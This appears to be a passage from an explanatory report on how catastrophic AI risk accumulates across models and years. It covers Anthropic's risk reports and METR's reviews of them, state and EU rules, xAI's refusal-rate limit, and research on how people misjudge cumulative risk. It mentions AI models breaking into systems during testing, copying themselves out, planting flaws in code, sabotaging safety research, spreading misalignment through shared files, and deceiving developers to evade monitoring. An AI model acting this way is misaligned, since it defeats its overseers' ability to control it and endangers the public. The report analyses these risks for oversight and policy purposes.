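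This works only if the early attempts fail or do harm that Anthropic can reverse. With a single attempt, the chance of noticing is 10%. The report therefore discusses irreversible threats separately, and argues that safeguards would probably stop those too. The attempts must also be independent, because a blind spot that hides the first attempt may hide all 50. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice, and points out that it discovered the break-ins its models had carried out during testing only when it searched old records after OpenAI's disclosure.

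Those incidents contributed to the higher rating. Anthropic maintained that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. This was sensible, because an estimate of expected harm has to include the chance that the argument is wrong, and a small chance of a serious error can add more to that estimate than all the risks the argument covers.

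Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could never have justified rating the total risk "very low", because the total includes the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned, which Anthropic rates as "low". This objection is correct if the words have fixed meanings, but Mowshowitz also notes that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium". Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium".

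A more basic objection is that the report is incomplete. Anthropic examines eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or planting flaws in code to help a future model. Mowshowitz calls the list useful but doubts that ruling out eight known dangers is much evidence against an unknown ninth. The misalignment analysis also excludes harm from honest mistakes and careless work. Nuclear assessors can also overlook accident paths, but they can at least compare their estimates with thousands of reactor-years of experience.

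### Marginal and industry-wide risk

Anthropic's reports assess each danger in two ways. The *marginal* risk is how much Anthropic's systems add to the risk other developers already create. The *absolute* risk, as Anthropic defines it, is the risk the whole industry would create if every developer had similar models and practices.

Marginal risk works well for independent accidents. If ten developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is just under 1%. Removing one developer lowers it by almost exactly 0.1%, so adding up the ten marginal risks gives nearly the right total.

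For deliberate misuse, the same method can leave a large risk unreported. If ten developers offer equally capable models that together create a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, withdrawing one model would leave the risk close to 1%, because attackers would use another. Each developer could then correctly report a marginal risk of almost zero, and the ten reported risks would add up to far less than 1%.

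The industry-wide figure avoids this problem and is the closest that Anthropic's reports come to adding up risk across companies. But it describes a hypothetical industry in which every developer is as careful as Anthropic. The true total could be much higher if some developers have weaker safeguards, or lower if most have less capable models.

The distinction also affects Anthropic's commitments. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. The February 2026 version dropped this commitment. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. That may be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and if all of them do, no developer is responsible for the total risk. As a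 partial check, Anthropic's board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any report in which marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead.

### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

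In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It said its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without major incidents or dramatic new signs of capability.

The five weeks without a failure are evidence against frequent, obvious failures, since many people had used the model in ways that testers might not have tried. They are much weaker evidence about the months ahead. Taken alone, they would imply only a 9% to 30% chance of getting through the next 50 weeks without one, depending on the prior. METR had other evidence too, so its confidence could reasonably be much higher.

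A short record is also especially likely to miss sabotage. A model that sabotages safety research may leave no visible incident, and the catastrophe it contributes to could come years later. Even a break-in can go unnoticed. When METR wrote its review, Anthropic had not yet discovered the break-in that involved an early version of the same model during testing in January.

METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, which rated the danger "very low". In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating and found significant problems with the rigour of the argument. This does not mean that METR thought the risk was high. Under the definition in *Safety Cases*, however, a developer that fails to support its estimate has not made a safety case, even if the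 estimate is right.

Reviewers have varied in their independence and access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

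METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in November 2026. The reviewers had a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI to make AI progress twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

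These two findings are compatible because the first is about the risk at one date and the second is about how quickly it may grow. If AI is speeding up its own development, the hazard rate could rise sharply between reports, and a low rating in July would be weak evidence of the risk in December. The review also appeared 16 weeks after the date it covers. New reports are due every three to six months, so outside confirmation can arrive when most of the time until the next report has passed.

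### Other developers' reports

Other developers' documents from 2026 vary in whether they reach an overall judgement. In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers Meta's report on its model Muse Spark notably better than xAI's document on Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's on GPT-5.5, because Meta combines its evidence into an overall assessment of the risk of losing control of the model. OpenAI provides substantially more evidence on this risk than xAI, including about how it monitors its models.

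If a company gives an overall judgement of risk, outsiders can challenge it, as METR did with Anthropic's. Without one, each reader has to work out how the evidence fits together. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations don't replace that judgement, because they cover failures far more common and less serious than a catastrophe.

Redwood Research is mainly concerned about misalignment that spreads between copies of a model while they are in use, a danger that Meta's report does not mention. For example, one copy might leave notes or instructions in shared files that lead other copies to behave the same way. Anthropic's report on Mythos does discuss this danger, and Redwood largely agrees with its analysis, but finds that the later sections on overall risk never refer to it.

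Spread of this kind would undermine a simple safety case's assumptions that copies fail independently and at a constant rate. One failure could cause others, and the failure rate would rise during the deployment window, so a test of fresh copies at the start could seriously underestimate the risk by the end. A developer who asked to extend the window would then need to test copies that had been in use for months, along with the files and records they shared.

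## Limits on catastrophic risk in AI laws and company policies

Three American states define catastrophic AI risk by the harm a single incident could cause. The EU's code of practice deals with the risks from each model, and company policies mostly set limits on what a model can do or how it behaves in tests. None of these rules caps the total risk from all models over a stated number of years.

### What the state laws count

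California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", which took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. In the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

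- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds and the words "single incident". A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three definitions "virtually identical". The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, though some of the main duties in Illinois start a year later.

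These definitions specify how bad an incident has to be, but not how likely. A "foreseeable and material" risk could mean a chance of one in 100 or one in 100,000, over a year or the whole life of a model.

The laws also set no maximum level of risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous models. They must follow it, and summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk whenever they release a new model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

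From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit. The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. A developer could therefore pass the audit with thresholds that allow a high risk, as long as it kept to them.

Under all three laws, each company assesses its own models, and no agency has to add the risks together.

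### Sixty deaths, together or apart

Suppose frontier models contribute to 60 deaths in a year. The laws treat those deaths differently depending on how many incidents they come from and what the models did.

| What happens | Catastrophic under the definition? | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model carries out one unsupervised cyberattack that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes |
| Developers or users lose control of a model on 60 separate occasions, and one person dies each time | No | Yes, each time |
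| A model gives expert help with chemical weapons to 60 unconnected poisoners, who kill one person each | No | No |
| Sixty patients die after following a model's mistaken medical advice | No | No |

The last row would probably stay the same even if one mistake killed all 60 patients on the same day, because the listed kinds of conduct don't include honest errors. The third row would change if one poisoner killed all 60 people in one attack.

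The same applies to money. A single $1.2 billion theft by an unsupervised AI agent exceeds the threshold, but 12,000 thefts of $100,000 each do not, unless a court treats them as one incident. It might do so if copies of one model carried them out in a coordinated campaign, but this is uncertain because none of the three laws defines "single incident".

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have covered such a campaign more clearly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis, gives the draft's wording as "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The draft had a higher threshold of more than 100 people. The final law covers a single attack that kills 60 people, which the draft did not, but it may not cover a campaign that kills 120 people one at a time. Even the draft probably would not have covered unconnected poisoners, since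 they share no scheme.

Small incidents can still matter under the final definition, because it concerns the risk of a future incident. Sixty poisonings would be strong evidence that a model could help someone carry out a much larger attack, and a developer that ignored them might struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

The laws also require developers to report some smaller harms. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. This includes any loss of control of a frontier model that causes even one death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July draft counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights, but the final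 law counts it only if it leads to death or injury. Excluding these near misses removes some of the most useful evidence for estimating the rate of a disaster that has never happened.

State agencies will publish yearly summaries of the reported incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. But the summaries will be anonymised, and the original reports are exempt from public records laws. If a summary lists ten loss-of-control incidents, outsiders may be unable to tell whether they came from ten unrelated faults or from a single fault in a widely used model.

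### The EU code's limits for each model

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to more than the state laws require. Before putting a model on the market, they must decide whether its "systemic risks" are acceptable. If they are not, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again.

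Each company chooses its own acceptable level of risk. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies have to set measurable tiers of risk in advance, based on what a model can do. This stops a company from relaxing its standard just before a release it wants to make. It can still change the standard at other times, but it has to record how and why.

Under the code, companies assess risk separately for each model and each type of systemic risk. A company with five models could find each one acceptable without estimating their combined risk. The gap is much larger across companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's computing threshold by the end of 2028. If 300 models each had an independent 0.1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 26%.

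The code does address exposure in a few places. When companies identify risks, they are supposed to consider how quickly people are adopting their models. At least once a year while a model is on the market, they have to review whether their framework is still suitable given how they expect people to use their models over the next 12 months. This comes close to setting a time horizon for risk, but companies don't have to state the probability of a catastrophe over those 12 months. Companies may also use forecasts made jointly with other developers to estimate when their models will reach a higher tier of risk. These forecasts pool information about capabilities but don't combine the companies' risks.

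### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The same model can be within a limit based on capability but over a limit based on risk, or the reverse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might require that its model raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by no more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a model needs more safeguards.

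A capability threshold does not depend on exposure. A model that can help a novice make a weapon crosses it whether the model has a hundred users or a hundred million. A risk threshold can depend on exposure, but only if its definition includes whose use it covers and for how long. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone will acquire a biological weapon. If that means 0.01 percentage points per release, 100 releases would add up to about one percentage point.

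Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to justify accepting whatever risk its new model turns out to have. Stating limits in terms of risk also lets a company compare dangers and spend its safety budget where it will do the most good. And it doesn't tie the company to particular safeguards that may soon be out of date.

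The main objection to these limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. A strict limit could also tempt companies to understate the risk, since the company that wants to release a model is usually the one estimating its risk. Choosing a limit also requires judging how much harm society should accept in return for AI's benefits, which are hard to predict because AI has so many uses.

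For now, the three researchers therefore recommend basing most decisions on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds mainly to help set them. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a company accepts a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that its model will help someone to carry out a mass-casualty attack. It estimates that 200 people a year will seriously try to get such help, and that unrestricted help would raise each person's chance of success by one in 100,000. The yearly risk without safeguards is then

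200 × 1/100,000 = 1/500,

which is 20 times the limit. The company can release the model only if its safeguards keep the help from at least 19 of every 20 people who seek it. A weaker model that raised each person's chance of success by less than one in 2 million would need no safeguards, so that is where the capability threshold belongs. The company would then have to find a test that shows roughly when a model reaches that point.

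The limit in this calculation has to tighten as the number of would-be attackers grows. If the model's popularity tripled that number to 600, the safeguards could fail for no more than one attacker in 60. A company that set its capability threshold once and never rechecked exposure would miss the need for a tighter limit.

Few AI companies have published explicit limits on catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. The scores cover only published policies, so a company may have more precise limits internally. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has weakened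 an unpublished limit.

### Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, did publish a number. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 treats a model as acceptable for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests that the model is supposed to refuse. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, listed that version of the framework as the current one in November 2025.

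This criterion counts answers per query. It doesn't limit the number of queries, the number of people who make them or the period. If a model is right at the limit and each query has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in 14 tries is

1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%.

If a model refuses 95% of restricted queries, an attacker needs 45 tries to have a 90% chance of getting an answer. In the earlier example, the company could tolerate one would-be attacker in 20 getting help. A 95% refusal rate would achieve that only if each attacker gave up after one attempt. If each made 14 attempts, about half of them would get an answer, and if one answer were enough help, the yearly risk would be ten times the company's limit. To hold successful attackers to one in 20 when each makes 14 attempts, the model could answer only about one restricted query in 270.

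Real attempts are not independent, which could make the true figure better or worse. If the model always answers questions on one in every 20 restricted subjects and never answers questions on the rest, someone who needs information on one of the others will get nothing however often they ask. But people learn from refusals and reword their requests, so the 14th attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Most answers to restricted queries do no harm, because the person asking is just curious or couldn't use the information.

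Anyone with access to the model and a suitable set of queries can check this criterion. If the model answered none of about 60 varied queries, the rule of three would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 20. Showing a rate below 1 in 270 would take about 800 queries. Either test would take much less work than estimating the yearly probability of an attack, which might be impossible to verify. A limit per query would be far more informative if the company also published how many restricted queries it receives and how many attempts a determined user typically makes before the company blocks them.

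### Anthropic's policy and the risk from other developers

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors did. It argued that the overall level of catastrophic risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one", so no company can keep it low alone.

The new policy therefore has two sets of standards: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, and what every leading developer would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the second set alone. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic plans to maintain its existing filters and security. Under the industry-wide standard, each developer would have to make a strong argument that its models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely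 to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too, but does not guarantee it.

A pause by one company would backfire if it raised its competitors' risk of causing a catastrophe by more than the risk it removed. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe and each of four competitors has a 0.5% risk, for a total of about 2.1%. If the careful developer stops, the total falls to 2.0%. But if its users move to the competitors and raise their risk by a tenth, the total becomes 2.2%. The pause increases the total if the competitors' risk rises by more than a twentieth. If all five developers were equally dangerous, the others' risk would have to rise by more than a quarter. Anthropic's argument is much stronger for a company that is far safer than its rivals, but there is no agreed way to check which companies are. This calculation also leaves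 out the safety research that a careful company could no longer do, which Anthropic considers another drawback of pausing.

Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry if several companies judge their own risk against their competitors'. Anthropic has tried to limit this with commitments that depend on what other companies do. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises that if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

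Neither set of standards includes a number for the total risk, and the wording about individuals allows a large total. If each of 10 million users' chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year rose by one in a billion, nobody would call the increase significant for any one user, but together the increases would add about one percentage point to the annual risk.

Anthropic also defines "catastrophic" differently from the state laws. Its policy focuses on the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company addresses the legal definitions in separate documents. An incident that killed 60 people could count as catastrophic under California law but fall far short of the harms the policy is meant to prevent. Anyone adding up the risks in different companies' reports would first have to check that the reports refer to the same kind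 of event.

### Harm without a decisive event

All the state definitions assume that there will be an incident. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* argues that some serious harms may never produce one. Its example is someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who read the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. Over many conversations, though, the chatbot learns which explanations the person accepts and keeps supporting the same view, until the person finds it hard to consider any other.

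Repetition can also change the effect of each reply. A claim can seem more credible the tenth time, and advice can be more persuasive once the person trusts the adviser. Harmless details that someone shares for separate tasks can reveal a great deal when combined. A sample of replies with no bad ones therefore doesn't show that a chatbot is safe for years of use.

This argument is about what could happen, and the paper's example is an illustration. The paper draws on social media research, where effects vary widely between people, without assuming that chatbots will have the same effects. It also notes that repeated use can do good. In some studies, people felt less lonely right after using AI companions.

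The paper's explanation of why such harms are hard to study also makes a good case for laws based on incidents. Investigators can copy a dangerous reply and establish when it was sent and which model produced it. If a chatbot user is isolated, the chatbot may have caused the isolation, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Finding out requires comparing them with similar people over months or years, and an average result can hide serious harm to a small group. A developer can't report an event within 72 hours if nobody can say when it occurred, and a court can't easily fine a company for a gradual change with many possible causes.

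Gradual harm is hard to prove, but that does not justify ignoring many small incidents that are each easy to identify. The 60 separate losses of control in the earlier example each have a date, a victim and a model, and developers already have to report them. A law could set a second threshold for the total harm from one model, or from one shared fault, over a year. Aviation regulators similarly estimate the deaths that a fault will cause across a whole fleet. A yearly threshold would lead to disputes about which incidents share a cause, but investigators could settle many of them with the developer's records.

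A yearly threshold would still miss harms that build up slowly, such as a person's views gradually narrowing. To detect these, regulators could require large developers to fund studies that follow users over time, or to give independent researchers the data to do so. The studies would take too long to inform decisions about releasing a particular model, but they could show whether features that successive models share, such as long-term memory or a tendency to agree with the user, cause harm over years of use.

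## How people judge repeated and alternative risks

Most laws, risk reports and company limits state risk per incident, per model or per query, so readers have to work out the total themselves. Experiments since the 1970s have found that few people can do this accurately. Many guess far too low, but a substantial share guess too high, and the more common error depends on the task.

### Anchoring on a single event

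Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw one red marble from a bag that is half red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times running from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, putting the marble back each time | 52% |

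Most people preferred a conjunctive bet, in which every event has to happen, with a 48% chance of winning to a bet with a 50% chance. They also preferred the 50% bet to a disjunctive bet, in which any one success is enough, with a 52% chance. They overestimated the chance of winning the conjunctive bet and underestimated the chance of winning the disjunctive one.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained this by anchoring, the tendency to start from a readily available number and adjust it too little. In the bets, the anchors are the 90% and 10% chances of a single draw. In another demonstration, they gave students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The median guess was 512 among students who saw the numbers in this order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably worked out the first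 few steps and didn't adjust the result enough.

If this account is right, people will underestimate the risk of failure in any system with many essential parts, such as a nuclear reactor, because they anchor on each part's small risk. They will also be too optimistic about plans in which every step has to succeed.

Averaging could explain some of the same mistakes. In *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two events alone, which can't be correct. Someone who averaged a 30% risk and a 10% risk would make this mistake by answering 20%, while someone who anchored on 30% and adjusted upwards would not. The two explanations are harder to tell apart for a repeated risk that never changes, because averaging gives the risk of a single occasion and anchoring gives a figure not far above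 it.

### Risks over many years

The marble bets show which way people err, but not by how much. Later researchers asked for numerical estimates. Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990, *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises*) asked people about the chance of avoiding pregnancy with different contraceptives over several years. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) reports that only half of the participants in that study realised that this chance always falls over time. The others thought it would stay the same, rise, or go up and down. Even those who realised that it falls often underestimated how fast.

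The participants also failed to notice that a small difference in yearly risk can become a large one. McCloy and colleagues illustrate this with two drugs, one with a 1% yearly risk of a side effect and the other with a 3% risk. Over ten years, those risks grow to 10% and 26%.

People can underestimate a repeated risk even when they overestimate the risk of a single occasion. According to Ela's (2017) summary of earlier research, young adults tend to overestimate the chance of pregnancy from having unprotected sex once but underestimate it for repeated unprotected sex.

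In 1997, Doyle reported four studies of the rules people use to add up risk. In one scenario, as McCloy and colleagues describe it, a house had a 0.5% chance of damage from a natural hazard each year. Participants estimated the chance either that the house would escape damage or that the hazard would hit it at least once, over periods from a month to 50 years. Similar questions about contraceptives covered periods of up to 25 years.

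When asked about the chance of escaping harm, 50% of participants in the contraceptive studies and 25% in the hazard studies did not see that it falls over time. When asked about the chance of suffering harm at least once, only 28% and 16%, respectively, did not see that it rises. People seem to grasp the rising chance of harm more easily than the falling chance of escaping it, although each implies the other.

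Few participants guessed. Most applied a rule, but nearly always the wrong one. Only two people used the correct method to estimate the chance of escaping harm, and nobody used it to estimate the chance of suffering harm. Some gave the one-year risk for every period. The most common rule for estimating the chance of suffering harm was to multiply the yearly risk by the number of years. This table applies both rules to three examples.

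| Method | 0.5% a year for 50 years | 10% a year for 10 years | 10% a year for 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 22% | 65% | 93% |
| Repeat the one-year risk | 0.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Multiply by the number of years | 25% | 100% | 250% |

Some of those who multiplied gave probabilities above 100%, while others abandoned the rule when it produced such answers. So within the same studies, some people greatly underestimated cumulative risk and others overestimated it.

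### Why the problems are hard

McCloy and colleagues argue that people without training in probability judge risk by imagining the possible outcomes and estimating what proportion of them are bad. This works for simple problems, but the number of possibilities grows quickly when a risk is repeated. If a drug has a one-in-three chance of causing harm each time someone takes it, three doses produce 27 equally likely sequences, more than most people can keep track of in their heads. At least one dose causes harm in 19 of them.

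An easier way is to follow only the people who are still unharmed. If 27 people take the drug, 18 should escape harm from the first dose. Of those 18, 12 should escape harm from the second, and of those 12, eight should escape harm from the third. Each step is simple arithmetic, as long as one remembers to work from the latest group.

The researchers wrote a computer program that follows this method. When they left out part of the method, the program made the most common mistakes. The next table starts with 1,000 people who face a 20% risk on each occasion.

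| Method | Unharmed after one occasion | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: take 20% of those still unharmed, subtract, repeat | 800 | 640 | 512 |
| Subtract the same 200 people each time | 800 | 600 | 400 |
| Subtract 200 from the original 1,000 each time | 800 | 800 | 800 |

If this account is right, people should give better answers when questions direct their attention to the unharmed group. The first experiment tested this on 37 people at Trinity College Dublin, mostly undergraduates. They worked through three problems, about a contraceptive, a toxic fruit and an eye infection, with risks of 10%, 20% and 30% on each of three occasions. They had paper but no calculators.

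All participants answered a series of questions that led up to the cumulative risk. For half of them, each new question was only about the people who had escaped harm so far, for example "how many of those people who did not suffer from the infection" in the first year would also escape it in the second. For the other half, each question was about the original 1,000 people.

Participants whose questions tracked the unharmed people gave an average of 22.0 correct answers out of 24, compared with 15.4 for the rest. They also did better on the final question for each problem, which was how many people would suffer harm at least once, averaging 2.1 correct answers out of 3 compared with 1.1. Both groups did much better than participants in earlier studies, probably because the questions broke the problem into steps.

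The experiment also compared percentages ("30%") with frequencies ("30 out of every 100 people"). Frequencies had helped in well-known experiments where people estimated the chance that a patient with a positive medical test was ill, but they made no reliable difference here. Participants averaged 18.3 correct answers with frequencies and 19.3 with percentages. Among those whose questions kept referring back to the original 1,000, the averages were 14.2 with frequencies and 16.7 with percentages, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

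This is weak evidence that frequencies never help with cumulative risk. Each of the four groups had only nine or ten people, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. All the groups gave their answers as numbers of people out of a total, so even those who read percentages had to think in frequencies. McCloy and colleagues acknowledge this possible objection and add that it is unclear what the natural way to count a risk that builds up over time would be.

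In the second experiment, 58 students answered questions about the fruit alone, this time about how many people would fall ill rather than how many would escape. When the questions followed the people who were still well, 58% of students gave the correct number who would fall ill at least once over three portions, compared with only about a quarter when the questions did not.

The students' rough work shows that 12 of the 58 added the same number of victims each time, which gives 600 instead of the correct 488. Four kept the number constant at 200. So among those who used an identifiable wrong rule, three times as many overestimated as underestimated.

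### Insight or arithmetic?

People might fail at these problems because they don't understand how risks combine, or because they understand but can't do the multiplication. In *Is there something special with probabilities?*, Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) tried to separate these two explanations in three experiments with Uppsala University students.

Some students saw a whisky production line with four steps, each with its own chance of an error, and estimated the chance of at least one error in the finished product. Others saw each step's chance of going right and estimated the chance that all four would. With error risks of 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%, the chance of at least one error is 7.8%. Adding the four risks gives 8%, and averaging them gives 2%.

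In the first experiment, 40 students answered 36 questions without help, practised on 60 more and saw the correct answer after each, then took the test again. Half worked on the whisky problem. The rest worked on a problem about how virus levels determine the amount of a substance in the blood, which used the same mathematics but didn't involve chance.

Before the practice, most students put the chance of at least one error too low and the chance of no errors too high, which is the bias that averaging produces. Practice reduced the typical error in their estimates, across all the groups, from about 23 percentage points to 9. The students also did well on risks outside the range they had practised on, so they had not just memorised examples.

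Most of the students had not learned to multiply the probabilities. Those who saw error risks had generally switched from averaging them to some form of adding, and had learned to correct for the sum being too high. Some appeared to report a fixed share of the sum, such as 80%. Two added up the numbers but never answered much above 70%, the highest total they had seen during practice. The only group in which some students seemed to multiply was the one that saw each step's chance of success, where the calculation needs no subtraction.

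The second experiment, with another 40 students, included easier cases in which only one or two steps could go wrong. Many students now seemed to realise from the start that the risks don't simply add up. After practice, students shown the chances of success gave answers consistent with multiplication, and those shown the risks of error did about equally well by adding.

For the third experiment, Juslin and colleagues changed the scale so that adding would give the right answer. They converted each probability p into a score:

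score = −100 × log₂(1 − p).

One scale converts probabilities into points, so that people can combine independent risks by adding. A 50% risk scores 100 points, and two independent 50% risks add up to 200 points, which corresponds to 75%, the correct probability that at least one occurs. The 12 students who used this scale did better than the 24 who saw probabilities as numbers or coloured bars, and the bars worked no better than the numbers. After practice, the students using the scale gave almost perfect answers.

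The researchers conclude that people have a rough understanding of how risks combine but can do the multiplication only in simple cases. The third experiment supports this, since the students did much better when they didn't have to multiply. But they also gave their answers in points, so they never had to convert 200 points back into 75%. A member of the public reading a risk score would need to know what it meant.

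The conclusion also seems too generous to people who have had no practice. Averaging the risks reflects a misunderstanding as well as bad arithmetic, because the chance that at least one thing goes wrong can't be lower than the largest single risk, and an average usually is. Even with the new scale, the students began with the bias that averaging produces, although adding four numbers is no harder than averaging them. Some of Doyle's participants did not see that the chance of suffering harm rises over time. Many people apparently lack the insight at first, but an hour or less of feedback teaches them enough to approximate the total risk by addition, which is accurate enough while the total is small.

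### Looking at one occasion at a time

Some people may never try to add up the risk because they consider each occasion by itself. Psychologists call this narrow bracketing. The standard example is a smoker who correctly thinks that one more cigarette will do almost no harm, makes the same judgement about every cigarette, and never considers their combined effect over a lifetime.

Narrow bracketing can make people too worried about risk as well as too relaxed. Investors who track their shares over short periods can worry too much about losses that would probably even out over the years they plan to hold the shares.

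Wang, Baum and Critcher (2023) reported seven experiments on gambles and business decisions in *Needing Everything (or Just One Thing) to Go Right*. Getting tails on two coin flips is about as likely as rolling a die eight times without a six (25% and 23%), but each flip has a 50% chance of going well, while each roll has an 83% chance. When everything had to go right, people preferred to spread the risk over many steps, as with the die rolls. When one success was enough, they preferred fewer steps with a better chance at each.

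People still had these preferences when the researchers told them that the overall chances were equal, or controlled for their beliefs about those chances. This suggests that the preferences don't come only from anchoring, which could make the eight rolls seem likelier to succeed overall. The preferences were weaker when people would learn all the results at once. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that people care about how confident they will feel at each step and neglect the number of steps.

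Getting through a century without a catastrophe also requires every year to go right. If the finding carries over, people will be more comfortable with a small risk every year than with a single large one, even if the totals are equal. A regulator who approved 400 deployment windows one by one, each with a 0.1% risk, might feel confident every time and never consider the total risk of 33%. However, these experiments measured preferences and mostly involved gains and losses of money.

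### When a list of causes makes an outcome seem less likely

Splitting a risk by cause can mislead people as much as splitting it by time. In 2023, Karmarkar and Kupor reported 13 experiments on what they called the unlikelihood effect. In one, people read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a new infection from a flea bite. Some then read that one kind of flea accounted for all 58%, while others read that seven kinds accounted for 7% to 10% each. Those who read about seven kinds rated the infection as less likely, although the total was the same. Karmarkar and Kupor proposed that small numbers prompt people to think the outcome is unlikely.

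*Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed the data and found that a minority of participants caused much of the effect. In most of the experiments, the majority gave ratings near the true total whether or not they saw a list, but a few of those who saw one gave extremely low ratings. In five experiments, people who saw the list did not see the total.

The researchers then repeated the flea experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their ratings. The unlikelihood effect was absent among those who mentioned the 58% and very large among those who didn't, some of whom had averaged the percentages instead of adding them. People may have made up their explanations afterwards, so this result alone doesn't prove that confusion caused the low ratings.

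Further experiments tested this by making the numbers easier to understand. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Scenario | Help given | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Seven kinds of flea, total 58% | None | 0.70 |
| Same | Pie chart | 0.23 |
| Same | A similar sum to solve first | 0.00 |
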